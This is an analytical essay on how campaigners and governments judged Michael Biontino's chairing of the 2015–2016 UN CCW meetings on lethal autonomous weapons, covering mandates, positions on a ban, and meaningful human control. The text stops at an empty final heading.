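# How Campaigners and Governments Judged Michael Biontino's Chairmanship of the UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons, 2015–2016

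## What Biontino chaired and what a chair could decide

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' working name for weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots. In 2015 and 2016 states had not agreed on a definition, and governments generally believed that no such weapons existed yet. The first international meeting devoted to them took place in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Michael Biontino, Germany's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the next two meetings, in April 2015 and April 2016.

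France proposed and ran the first meeting, as Jeangène-Vilmer (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, and the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired it, though people sometimes wrongly credit Biontino. Six months later, in November 2014, the CCW's member states agreed to hold a second meeting. The president of their annual conference, Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, appointed Biontino to chair it after consulting governments.

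Much of what follows on procedure comes from Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban. She wrote a long account of each meeting, the first of which is *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014). Her head counts nearly match other observers' figures, but her judgements need more caution because she was an interested party.

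### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW contains few prohibitions of its own. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) describes it as an umbrella, in which the main text sets out how states join and separate protocols deal with the weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that cannot be detected in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States can negotiate more, and supporters of a ban wanted a sixth. By December 2016 the treaty had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

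Those parties decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. According to Jeangène-Vilmer, campaign groups suspected certain governments of keeping the subject in the CCW because this rule let them control the pace. The suspicion had a basis in earlier talks. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalls that the CCW produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, after which Canada took the issue outside the CCW and secured the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway led a similar move on cluster munitions a decade later. A chair in 2015 could therefore fail by pushing so hard that he lost a major military power, or by making so little progress that he lost the states and groups that wanted a ban.

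Biontino chaired informal meetings of experts, which can discuss a subject but cannot negotiate. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's formal working group, can prepare proposals for a new protocol. Such groups had worked on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions over the previous two decades. They are usually "open-ended", which in UN usage means that any state may attend.

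Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, argued that a GGE would also widen participation, because outsiders could attend and the UN would translate the key documents. That advantage looks fairly small, since thirteen states that had neither joined nor signed the treaty came to the informal meeting of April 2015, and Biontino's preparatory papers were available in the official UN languages. The larger difference was that a GGE is expected to produce a result, though it is still a step short of treaty negotiations. The Campaign envisaged a GGE first and then a separate decision, at the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference in December 2016, to give negotiators a mandate.

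Meaningful human control, one of two ideas that ran through all the meetings, is the principle that a person must keep real control over the choice of targets and over each attack. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed it as the focus of discussion in May 2014, according to the group's paper *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. In the opening debate of April 2015, 18 of the 32 countries that spoke expressed interest in the phrase, though France found it "too vague" and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

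A preemptive ban would prohibit the weapons by treaty before any army fields them, as a CCW protocol did with blinding lasers in 1995. The Campaign held that a duty to maintain human control and a ban on the weapons amounted to the same thing. Most governments evidently disagreed, since only seven spoke for a ban at the 2015 meeting, while two-thirds of those in the opening debate endorsed some form of human control.

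### How he ran the meetings

The annual conference of CCW states set the subject, week and five-day limit for the meetings Biontino chaired. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) record of the 2015 meeting gives the full mandate, which was only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of autonomous weapons. Within those limits, the chair had a good deal of freedom.

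Biontino began by consulting governments and other interested parties in the months before the April 2015 meeting. A few weeks before it, he circulated a "food for thought" paper setting out the issues, along with an annotated programme. He also suggested that states submit their own papers, and Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did. UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* shows that Austria wrote on meaningful human control and Chile on human rights and ethics. He repeated the exercise in 2016 and again got five national papers, from Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland, plus a first working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Five papers is few for some ninety participating states, and only Japan contributed both times.

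Invited experts opened each session with presentations, after which delegations asked questions and made statements. Their number grew faster than the attendance did.

| Meeting | Chair | States attending | Invited speakers | Women among the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Simon-Michel (France) | 87 | 18 | 0 |
| April 2015 | Biontino (Germany) | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| April 2016 | Biontino (Germany) | 94 | 34 | 12 |

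These are the Campaign's figures. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counts 88 states in 2015, and Jeangène-Vilmer counts 95 in 2016. On any of these counts, turnout was high for an informal meeting and rose only slightly under Biontino.

The speakers held very different views. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told delegates that defining autonomy was straightforward and that states should act soon. Other speakers that week included military and legal specialists; Christof Heyns, the UN investigator whose 2013 report had called for a moratorium; and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. The 2016 speakers included a lieutenant colonel from the US Naval War College and Richard Moyes of Article 36 (UNODA, 2016). Campaigners had some influence on the choice of speakers.

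Biontino handed most sessions to "friends of the chair", ambassadors from other countries who presided in his place. In 2015 they came from Albania, Chile, Finland, Hungary, Sierra Leone, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. In 2016 Colombia and France replaced Albania and Hungary. The arrangement gave governments outside the main military powers a visible part in running the talks. None of the friends came from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or Israel, and none came from a country already calling for a ban, although Chile joined that group during the 2016 meeting.

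He probably had the most room to shape the talks through the agenda. He told UN Geneva that he had wanted to treat all the relevant issues "in a balanced way" and had proposed a more policy-oriented discussion than the year before. The 2015 programme gave two sessions to technology, two to the characteristics of the weapons, one to the laws of war, two to "overarching" questions and one to the way ahead. The overarching sessions covered ethics and human rights, which Wareham describes as topics the CCW had rarely if ever considered.

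In 2016 the talks focused more on definitions. One session that year listed "meaningful human control", the phrase most campaigners favoured, and "human judgment", the one Washington favoured, as concepts to refine. To prepare, the German government and the research institute SWP had held a workshop in Berlin a month earlier on defining autonomy.

The chair's last tool was his report, which the 2015 mandate required him to submit "under his or her own responsibility" and which had to reflect the discussions objectively. States neither negotiated nor adopted the text, so Biontino could describe disagreements without clearing each sentence with each delegation, but every delegation was free to ignore what he wrote. The chairs' reports carried little formal weight. At the December 2016 Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016),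 states welcomed the three informal meetings but only took note of the reports, the usual UN formula for acknowledging a text without endorsing it.

### What his two reports record

Biontino presented a draft of the first report, 27 pages long by Wareham's count, on the last afternoon of the 2015 meeting. The draft was cautious about the state of the debate. In the passage Morley quotes, Biontino wrote of "a general understanding that the debate needs further deepening". He added that delegations saw the CCW as the right place to continue, and that some indicated other forums could complement it. The passage supports more talks but leaves open whether they should take the form of another informal week or a GGE. Governments were to settle that in consultations before their annual conference in November.

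That week, Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan and Palestine wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring such weapons. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons but did not support a new law against them. Several states, including Sweden, preferred lesser steps such as sharing information. Others pointed to legal weapons reviews, which Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to carry out before it adopts a new weapon. The ICRC answered that national reviews were no substitute for considering limits internationally.

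The second report covered the April 2016 meeting, and Biontino presented it on 1 September to the committee preparing the Review Conference. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, summarised it for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a Campaign member organisation. By her account, the report started from the premise that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Wareham lists sixteen states that affirmed this in April, including Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The report recorded that some governments had said they did not intend to develop or acquire such weapons. It also recorded a widespread understanding that the state operating a weapon is accountable for the consequences. It contained one firm statement, that "designating decisions of life and death to a machine is unacceptable".

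States disagreed over what to do about it. Some wanted a prohibition, others a moratorium until there were agreed rules. Some thought existing legal reviews were inadequate for such weapons. The report also listed dangers, including unpredictable behaviour when autonomous systems meet one another and a widening gap between strong and weak sides in a war.

For future work, Biontino suggested further study of human control, more openness between states to build confidence, and a working definition. Jeangène-Vilmer describes a disagreement over the definition. One camp refused to discuss anything until there was one, which campaigners read as a blocking tactic, while another was content to leave it until later. The compromise was a provisional definition that was good enough to keep the talks moving.

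Roele also attributes the proposal for a GGE in 2017 to the report. UNODA lists two texts from the April 2016 meeting: a report under Biontino's personal responsibility, and a short set of recommendations that states agreed by consensus. The proposal for a GGE had the authority of the recommendations, which matters for judging the chair.

### The sentence added in November 2015

States could agree such a text because of a sentence added to the mandate. When they met on 13 November 2015, the Campaign was asking them to set up a GGE at once. They chose instead to hold a third informal meeting, again chaired by Biontino. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015) describes the intended outcome as a chair's summary, much as before. But Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided over the November meeting, secured agreement to add that the experts "may agree by consensus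 on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference to consider.

In UNODA's *CCW Meeting Takes Forward Mandate on Laws* (2015), Aryasinha called the stronger mandate "an important step forward". He had brokered it, so he had reason to praise it, but the description seems fair. The meeting had nothing to decide in 2015, but in 2016 it could send the Review Conference a text if every participating government agreed. Any one of them could therefore block it. The word "may" in the mandate meant that the meeting could also fulfil it without making any recommendations.

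The change also meant that, besides summarising what others had said, Biontino had to draft something they could all accept. Under the programme, a draft was due "at the earliest convenient time". On the opening Monday he told delegates they would have it early in the week. He scheduled open consultations for Wednesday evening and offered private talks to anyone who wanted them. Although he controlled the first draft and the timetable, there would be a final draft only if the states agreed to one.

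The main dates, up to the decision that ended the informal phase, are these:

- 13–16 May 2014: Simon-Michel chairs the first informal meeting.
- November 2014: CCW states agree to hold a second meeting, and Henczel then appoints Biontino to chair it.
- 13–17 April 2015: Biontino chairs the second meeting.
- 13 November 2015: States agree to a third meeting and allow it to make recommendations.
- 11–15 April 2016: Biontino chairs the third meeting, which agrees its recommendations on the last day.
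- 1 September 2016: Biontino presents his report to the preparatory committee.
- 16 December 2016: The Fifth Review Conference sets up a GGE to meet for ten days in 2017, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.

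## Those who wanted a ban: real progress, but too slow

Campaigners for a ban generally liked the meetings Biontino ran and disliked what governments decided to do next. Most of their published verdicts come from four organisations: the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which runs Reaching Critical Will. These verdicts are not independent, because the other three groups helped to found the Campaign and the organisations reused one another's phrases. When Wareham called the 2016 recommendations "unambitious", for instance, she was citing an editorial by Ray Acheson of WILPF.

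### The timetable they wanted

Steve Goose, a director at Human Rights Watch, laid out the group's plan on the first day of the April 2015 meeting. He told delegates that the CCW was not designed to be a "talk shop". Human Rights Watch wanted states to set up a GGE that November and give it three to four weeks of work during 2016. Once the Review Conference had authorised negotiations, states would agree Protocol VI, a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, within one or two years. The treaty text would have been ready by the end of 2018.

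Goose based the figure of three to four weeks on the CCW's history, arguing that states had made progress on a subject only when they devoted that much time to it in a single year. The three informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 lasted fourteen days in all, less than Human Rights Watch wanted for 2016 alone.

He also argued that states could discuss banning the weapons before defining them. Negotiators usually settle definitions last, he said, because that is when they decide what a treaty will cover. Gro Nystuen, one of the experts Biontino invited in 2016, told delegates much the same.

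The campaigners thought speed mattered because the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*, Goose told governments in November 2015 that more than 3,000 specialists in artificial intelligence and robotics had endorsed a ban since April. The specialists expected such weapons within "years, not decades", and feared they would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle. Acheson later pointed to Israel's Harpy drone and Britain's Taranis system as signs that the weapons were not far off, while admitting gaps in what outsiders knew.

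Article 36 had a different reason for hurrying, one that depended less on forecasts. In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a collection of its April speeches, the group said that governments opposed to a ban commonly defend a weapon as legal because nobody has prohibited it. Some speakers had suggested letting development go ahead during a "legal pause". The group asked whether anyone could think of a weapon that states had developed on those terms and then restricted.

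In the same speeches, the group explained why it thought a rule on human control would lead to a ban. A commander has less control over a weapon's effects if the weapon runs for longer, covers a wider area, uses a looser description of its targets, or operates where many people and objects fit that description. An attack therefore has to be limited in time and space, so that a person can judge the military need and the risk to civilians in that case. The group expected fully autonomous weapons to meet this requirement very rarely.

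### Their verdicts from April 2015 to December 2016

On the last day of the 2015 meeting, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, Goose called it "a very good week" for the CCW and for supporters of a ban. He thought diplomats had never discussed the subject in such depth. He was especially pleased by the long sessions on human rights law and ethics, and congratulated the member states on them. Biontino deserves some of the credit, since he drew up the programme.

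Goose then urged governments, "Don't go slow and don't aim low" in the decision due in November, adding that going slow and aiming low had been the CCW's downfall too many times before. Acheson was blunter about who was to blame, writing in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons* that most delegations had rejected the idea of machines making life-and-death decisions and that the only open resistance came from countries "determined to maintain their dominance in the hegemony of global violence". Both criticized governments, and neither faulted the way Biontino had run the week.

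In November 2015 states chose another week of informal talks over a GGE. The Campaign responded that the new mandate "lacks ambition", lacked urgency and continued the CCW's habit of going slow and aiming low. According to Reaching Critical Will, the Campaign did consider the added sentence on recommendations an improvement. The member states had written the mandate, and Biontino had no power to widen it.

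In his November speech, Goose also complained that the governments that had held out against a GGE had given no reason beyond calling it premature, and he worried that some wanted to drag out the talks "year after year". But Biontino's own government, Germany, had backed a GGE at the April meeting, according to Wareham, though for the narrower purpose of proposing transparency measures.

The criticism applied most directly to Biontino in April 2016, because he had drafted the recommendations that the campaigners found weak. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, called the proposed GGE "a welcome step" but its mandate "unambitious", since the group would only explore possible recommendations on options. Even so, Acheson blamed states, mostly rich and militarily advanced ones, that wanted to slow or prevent any restriction. Campaigners were well placed to judge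 this because they had attended the informal consultations on the text. States held three rounds of these and agreed only to Biontino's fourth draft. The campaigners did not suggest in their published assessments that a bolder draft would have achieved more.

Wareham's one criticism of how the meeting was run was a mild complaint about manners. On the Tuesday morning, copies of the first draft went round the room while non-governmental groups were speaking in favour of stronger action, which she wrote "did not escape attention".

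The United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), another Campaign member, reached a similar verdict in *Momentum builds for ban on killer robots, but progress is slow*. It welcomed the recommendations but thought states could do more in two years than explore options. It criticised the British government most sharply, citing a "lack of UK leadership".

By August 2016 Human Rights Watch was explicitly judging the chair's work separately from that of the states. At the committee preparing the Review Conference, it expressed appreciation for "the valuable work of Ambassador Biontino and others", but said the main story of the April meeting had been the member states' lack of ambition. Its speaker said everyone already knew the options and "we could put them on paper in an hour or two". The speaker said that Michael Møller, the head of the UN office in Geneva, and Angela Kane, the UN's former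 disarmament chief, had also lamented the pace.

The timetable had slipped by a year. Human Rights Watch now wanted four weeks of talks in 2017 and negotiations from 2018. Wareham, speaking for the Campaign at the same committee, recalled wide support in April for six weeks spread over 2017 and 2018 (Human Rights Watch, *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, CCW Fifth Review Conference Preparatory Committee*).

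At the Review Conference in December, Human Rights Watch thanked both Simon-Michel and Biontino "for guiding that progress in the CCW". It warned that progress would probably be unsatisfactory if the talks got less than three weeks in 2017, but states gave the GGE ten days.

These thanks are fairly weak evidence of what campaigners thought of Biontino. Speakers at UN conferences routinely thank chairs, and the December speech gave his predecessor the same credit. But Human Rights Watch did not have to name him. Wareham's speech to the preparatory committee had expressed appreciation only for "the work that has been done to date". The thanks seem sincere, but they do not mention anything specific he did. In April 2015, Article 36 more specifically praised the "useful background paper" he had circulated, because it treated meaningful human control as a central concern.

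### What campaigners obtained from the chair

The clearest change campaigners won from Biontino was in who spoke at the meetings. Article 36 noted that 17 experts filled 18 speaking slots at the 2014 meeting and none was a woman. In November 2014, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) began compiling a list of women experts, sorted by fields such as technology, military operations and policy. Its representatives met Biontino on 26 January 2015, gave him an eight-page version and asked him to end what they called "manpanels". They supplied a nine-page update for the 2016 meeting.

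The names in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) support the Campaign's count of ten women among that year's 30 speakers. Only the opening panel was all male. Wareham's report puts women's share of speakers in 2016 at 42%, but it lists twelve women by name, and 12 of 34 speakers is 35%. The increase over 2015 was therefore about two percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in Biontino's first year. Five of his eight friends of the chair in 2016 were also women.

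Biontino was probably not the only cause. Møller had started a scheme in 2015 to get Geneva's diplomats and UN agencies to commit to including women, and the Campaign credited both that scheme and its own lobbying. But Biontino, as chair, invited the speakers, and he acted on the request within three months. More of the Campaign's own members also spoke as invited experts, with five in 2016 compared with three in 2015.

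Campaigners also had regular access to him. They met him again in December 2015 to discuss the next meeting, and WILPF and the Dutch peace group PAX attended the consultations he held beforehand. At the first consultation on the draft recommendations, Wareham asked states to keep clear language on human control. Biontino was following a long-standing CCW custom in letting non-governmental groups attend such sessions, but in November 2015 Britain had asked for them to be kept out of an informal consultation, and Mexico had objected from the floor.

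Biontino gave campaigners less on substance. Before both meetings, the Campaign asked him to make meaningful human control a theme of every session. Delegates raised it all week in both years, but the 2016 programme listed it under the session on definitions. The agreed recommendations used "appropriate human involvement" instead of "meaningful human control" or Washington's phrase, and Wareham thought the wording awkward.

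### Pakistan and Cuba

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, according to Wareham, and it kept that position throughout Biontino's chairmanship. Morley quotes its delegate, Irfan Mahmood Bokhari, asking in April 2015 for a ban through "a dedicated protocol of the CCW". Pakistan supported a GGE that would report to the Review Conference the following year, close to the timetable Human Rights Watch wanted. It also worried that prolonged discussion might make the weapons seem legitimate, and it dismissed national weapons reviews as a domestic matter.

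Pakistan did not share the campaigners' faith in meaningful human control. In April 2016 it told the meeting that the term had "gained some traction" and that it offered an approach to the subject, but that it did not answer the technological, legal and moral questions. Pakistan evidently wanted states to agree on the ban itself. That week it also asked whether the CCW was paying enough attention to international security, and whether the UN General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, could help.

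By then Pakistan's ambassador, Tehmina Janjua, had also been chosen to preside over the 2016 Review Conference. The member states elected her unanimously on 13 November 2015, according to *Pakistan Elected as President of the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2015), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She was the first woman and the first representative of a developing country to hold the post, according to the ministry's *Pakistan's Ambassador Tehmina Janjua chairs successful CCW Review Conference*. She opened Biontino's April 2016 meeting. When he gavelled through the recommendations that Friday, Pakistan thanked him and said it hoped that states would set up the GGE.

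Pakistan was about to preside over the next stage, so its thanks were partly a duty of office. But it had wanted a GGE for a year, and Biontino had just delivered a consensus text proposing one. Pakistan had reason to be satisfied with him, even though a year of possible GGE work had been lost.

In a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, Pakistan compared autonomous weapons with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, and said they would make it easier to go to war. It wanted states already developing them to stop at once. Yet it asked only that the Review Conference consider the issue and decide "the next steps", without mentioning a protocol. This may have been because Janjua was due to preside over the conference and would need every government's agreement. Pakistan later described the conference's decisions, including the one on autonomous weapons, as "important and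 far-reaching", though it had chaired the conference itself.

Cuba was warmer about the 2015 meeting than most campaigners. It called the week "excellent", but asked for formal talks leading to a legal agreement and warned that debate must not "help legitimize" the weapons. By October 2015 it was willing to see a ban agreed in the CCW or elsewhere in the United Nations, according to its statement in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015). In April 2016 it distinguished fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which it thought states should regulate but not necessarily prohibit. It accepted the final recommendations that week as a compromise. Cuba or any other participating state that wanted a ban could have blocked the text under the consensus rule, but none did.

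### How the list reached fourteen

The Campaign's list of states that had endorsed a ban grew from five to fourteen during Biontino's time as chair, and more than half of the additions came in a single week in April 2016.

| When they endorsed a ban | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Pakistan | 5 |
| April 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine | 8 |
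| November 2015 | Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |

Some of the newcomers had moved toward a ban in stages. Chile had suggested a new CCW protocol in 2015, and a year later its representative told campaigners to "put us on the list". Costa Rica had asked for a GGE in October 2015 before calling for a ban in April 2016, citing the blinding-laser precedent. Mexico had long doubted that such weapons could comply with the laws of war. When it endorsed a treaty, it added that the negotiations need not take place in the CCW, which left open the option of negotiating elsewhere, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

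The Campaign was fairly strict about which countries it counted as calling for a ban. Reaching Critical Will had named China and Zambia among the countries calling for a ban in November 2015, but neither appears on the Campaign's June 2016 list. Zambia had said in April only that a ban must be "on the table". China had proposed banning "certain evil weapons" in advance, but disclosed little about its own position.

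It is hard to credit Biontino with this growth, because he took no public position on a ban. His meetings gave governments a chance to state their positions, but the Campaign had been lobbying them between sessions. The list of supporters also remained short. By mid-2016, fourteen of the 67 countries that had spoken publicly on the subject supported a ban, and none of them was a permanent member of the Security Council. Argentina, Panama and Peru joined them on the opening day of the Review Conference in December.

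## Those who wanted talks without a commitment to a ban

Most governments at Biontino's meetings neither called for a ban nor tried to stop the talks. They disagreed about when a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) should replace the informal meetings and what it should produce. Some doubted that a ban had a legal basis, while others thought nobody could yet say what a ban would cover.

### The Red Cross and limits on autonomy

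The ICRC, which promotes respect for the laws of war, did not join the call for a ban in 2015 or 2016. It asked states to limit autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. It set out its reasoning in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), its statement to the April meeting.

The ICRC counted any weapon with autonomy in those functions as an autonomous weapon. This included some weapons already in service, and the ICRC wanted states to learn from how people control them. In its view, control depends on the weapon behaving predictably and on strict limits on its task, targets, area and time of operation. A person should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Weapons that move around, adapt or operate in swarms could well be less predictable.

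Many governments, by contrast, insisted that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. The disagreement was partly about definitions, but it mattered in practice because states that start from existing weapons have evidence to examine and less reason to wait.

The ICRC left open whether human control during design and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon picks its target. It also did not mind whether states called this control "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". The best argument for this approach is that nearly every government already accepted some form of human control, so they could go straight to discussing how much was necessary.

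The ICRC urged the Review Conference to focus future work on finding those limits and to treat the matter as urgent. It did not ask for a GGE by name, though the work it described would have been hard to finish in another week of discussion. In May 2021 the ICRC went further and called for new binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

### States that wanted a GGE with an open outcome

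On the last day of the April 2015 meeting, 28 states spoke about what should happen next, and Wareham counted at least a dozen that asked for a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Step up the CCW mandate* (2015) later said that "most" of the speakers had asked for one, but her count does not clearly show a majority.

The table shows what some of them wanted, according to her notes. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the laws of war, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply even where no specific treaty rule does.

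| State | Preferred next step, April 2015 | Subjects it wanted to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | GGE | Weapons reviews, the Martens Clause, meaningful human control |
| Finland | GGE | Critical functions, how people and machines interact |
| Netherlands | GGE | Meaningful human control, command and control, peer review of weapons reviews |
| Switzerland | Any format, including a GGE | Best practice in weapons reviews, human control, ethics |
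| United States | Either format | Weapons reviews, as an interim step |
| France | Renewal of the informal mandate | Meaningful human control, responsibility |
| India | Renewal of the informal mandate | Common ground among delegations |
| Britain | Another informal meeting | The process for reviewing new weapons |
| China | Did not say | Wider participation |
| Russia | Did not say | None named |

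Austria argued that a GGE would give the work "a more authoritative basis". Finland had only just begun working out a national position and wanted more focused talks before the Review Conference.

Many governments were in Finland's position, which is probably the best argument for leaving the outcome open. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW*, interviewed officials from eleven countries for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). None would go beyond what their government had already said in Geneva, and delegations generally admitted that they were still learning. Several other governments declined to be interviewed because their positions were still at an early stage. Only Britain and the United States had published official policy documents. If a GGE had required its members to commit to a ban, most of them would have had to decide before they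 had a policy.

The Netherlands had a policy by April 2016. According to Wareham, it told the third meeting that it did not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium either. It promised to review this position in five years. A campaigner could fairly ask why a government that opposed deploying such weapons would not ask others to refrain too. The Dutch government thought existing humanitarian law was enough to deal with them.

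Switzerland's argument was more fully worked out. Its 2016 paper proposed defining the weapons as systems that take over from people tasks governed by the laws of war. The definition was deliberately broad because the Swiss thought it too early to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. A year earlier they had told delegates that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves" and that states should discuss control in relation to a clear goal. Few other proposals drew interest from such different governments. Canada and New Zealand endorsed the Swiss focus on compliance with the law, and Russia, which would not offer a definition of its own, called the Swiss one "interesting".

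In 2015, Greece asked on what legal basis states would prohibit an autonomous weapon that could fully comply with the laws of war. It was uncomfortable with machines making life-and-death decisions, but the only relevant principle it could find was the Martens Clause, and it doubted that this was a sufficient basis for binding rules. It still supported Austria's call for a GGE.

In the opening debate of April 2016, most of the 35 states that spoke backed a GGE and none spoke against it. Support had grown during Biontino's time as chair. His meetings may have helped, but the Review Conference, the natural time to move to a more formal stage, was also only eight months away.

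### The United States and "human judgment"

The United States was willing to accept a GGE but did not want to say what it should lead to. Michael Meier, who headed the US delegation, said in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) that it was "premature to try and determine where these discussions might or should lead". His delegation pointed out that states had spent only nine days on the subject by the end of that week.

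A year later, in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) was mainly concerned that delegations were still talking about different things. Some used "autonomous weapons" to mean machines that teach themselves, while others used the term so loosely that it covered computer-aided weapons already in service. The United States wanted to exclude drones, homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot. According to Meier, it thought states needed a clearer idea of the scope but not yet a definition.

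The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" came from a 2012 Defense Department directive, which adds requirements for approving autonomous weapons but neither encourages nor prohibits their development. Meier thought "meaningful human control" was subjective. He also objected to the term because, he said, the relationship between people and the machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use and is "not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target".

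Under US policy at the time, for example, the military could use human-supervised autonomous weapons to intercept sudden or mass attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, but not to select people as targets, unless senior officials approved otherwise. If a person has no time to consider each incoming missile, the important judgments come earlier, when people design and test the system and decide where to switch it on.

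This is a reasonable account of how such defences work, but "appropriate" is no less subjective than "meaningful". According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States also objected in November 2015 that the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", was "too narrow" and amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. The Campaign liked the phrase because it implied a ban.

The U.S. Delegation (2015) argued in a statement on ethics and human rights that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. It read the Martens Clause as a reminder that customary principles apply where no specific rule exists, not as a ban on any particular weapon. It considered the moral questions important but wanted delegates to keep them separate from the legal ones and to discuss them in relation to a particular weapon in a particular use. It said autonomy might make weapons more precise, or make governments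 more willing to send peacekeepers to prevent atrocities.

Meier judged the meetings by how much delegates learned. In April 2016 he said they were making "good, incremental progress", citing a much better understanding of the issues. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty text by 2018 and judged the talks by a different standard.

### Britain's case against new rules

Britain was more sceptical than the United States. In April 2015 it was "not convinced" of the value of additional guidelines or legislation, and it supported another informal meeting but did not endorse a GGE.

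The UK's reasons for not committing to a ban are clearest in a May 2016 letter to campaigners from Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, which Article 36 reprinted in *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016). Ellwood thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient and feared that a new treaty might weaken it by implying that it was not. He also expected autonomy to bring benefits, including more precise weapons and better disaster relief, which a hasty ban could put at risk. He wrote that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define", since delegates that April had disagreed about whether a ban would cover existing highly automated systems.

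Ellwood rejected the term "meaningful human control" because, he said, what counts as meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". Britain preferred to speak of an "intelligent partnership" between operator and machine. He nevertheless promised that British weapons would always be under human control and that Britain would never seek to develop lethal weapons that could operate without it.

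The point about definitions was probably his best, because the disagreement was real. But Britain had contributed to it by defining fully autonomous weapons very narrowly. It told the 2016 meeting that such a weapon would have to understand what a commander wants and why, and that existing highly automated weapons should be left out of the discussion. Article 36's briefing paper *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (April 2016) objected that such a futuristic definition left room for nearer-term weapons with too little human control. This objection seems strong, because Britain had said in 2015 that autonomous weapons "may never exist", so promising not to build them did little to limit what it could build.

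The same paper said Britain appeared to be the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. Ellwood's letter, written a month later, was slightly softer, since he rejected the need for a treaty "now".

Britain's most criticised action was its objection, on 13 November 2015, to campaigners attending an informal consultation on the plans for 2016, held during the annual meeting of CCW states. No other state supported the objection, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015), but the chair (Aryasinha, not Biontino) asked the campaigners to leave.

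Mexico then stated in the open session that the incident set no precedent, and the British ambassador privately told campaigners the same. According to the Campaign, non-governmental groups had been free to attend even informal CCW sessions since 1995. Reaching Critical Will called the request "a diplomatic error". These accounts all come from the groups Britain wanted to exclude, but they are specific and agree with one another. The exclusion was not repeated at Biontino's consultations in April 2016.

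### Russia's objection to formal talks

Russia supported more discussion but opposed making it formal. In November 2015, Russia said it was "premature to step up the mandate" because states were dealing with "virtual technology" that had no working models. It repeated the objection in April 2016, saying that delegations still disagreed about the subject and its scope.

The argument is sensible, because diplomats under pressure to produce a result may write rules that badly fit a weapon they cannot examine. Russia had also warned in 2015 against sorting weapons into good and bad by political criteria that have no place in humanitarian law. But it told the same meeting that the human role should grow as weapons become more autonomous.

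The ICRC's evidence weakens Russia's case. Some weapons already selected and attacked targets without human intervention, and states could have studied those. In any case, Russia did not block the recommendation for a Group of Governmental Experts, though the consensus rule allowed it to.

### What governments said about the chairing

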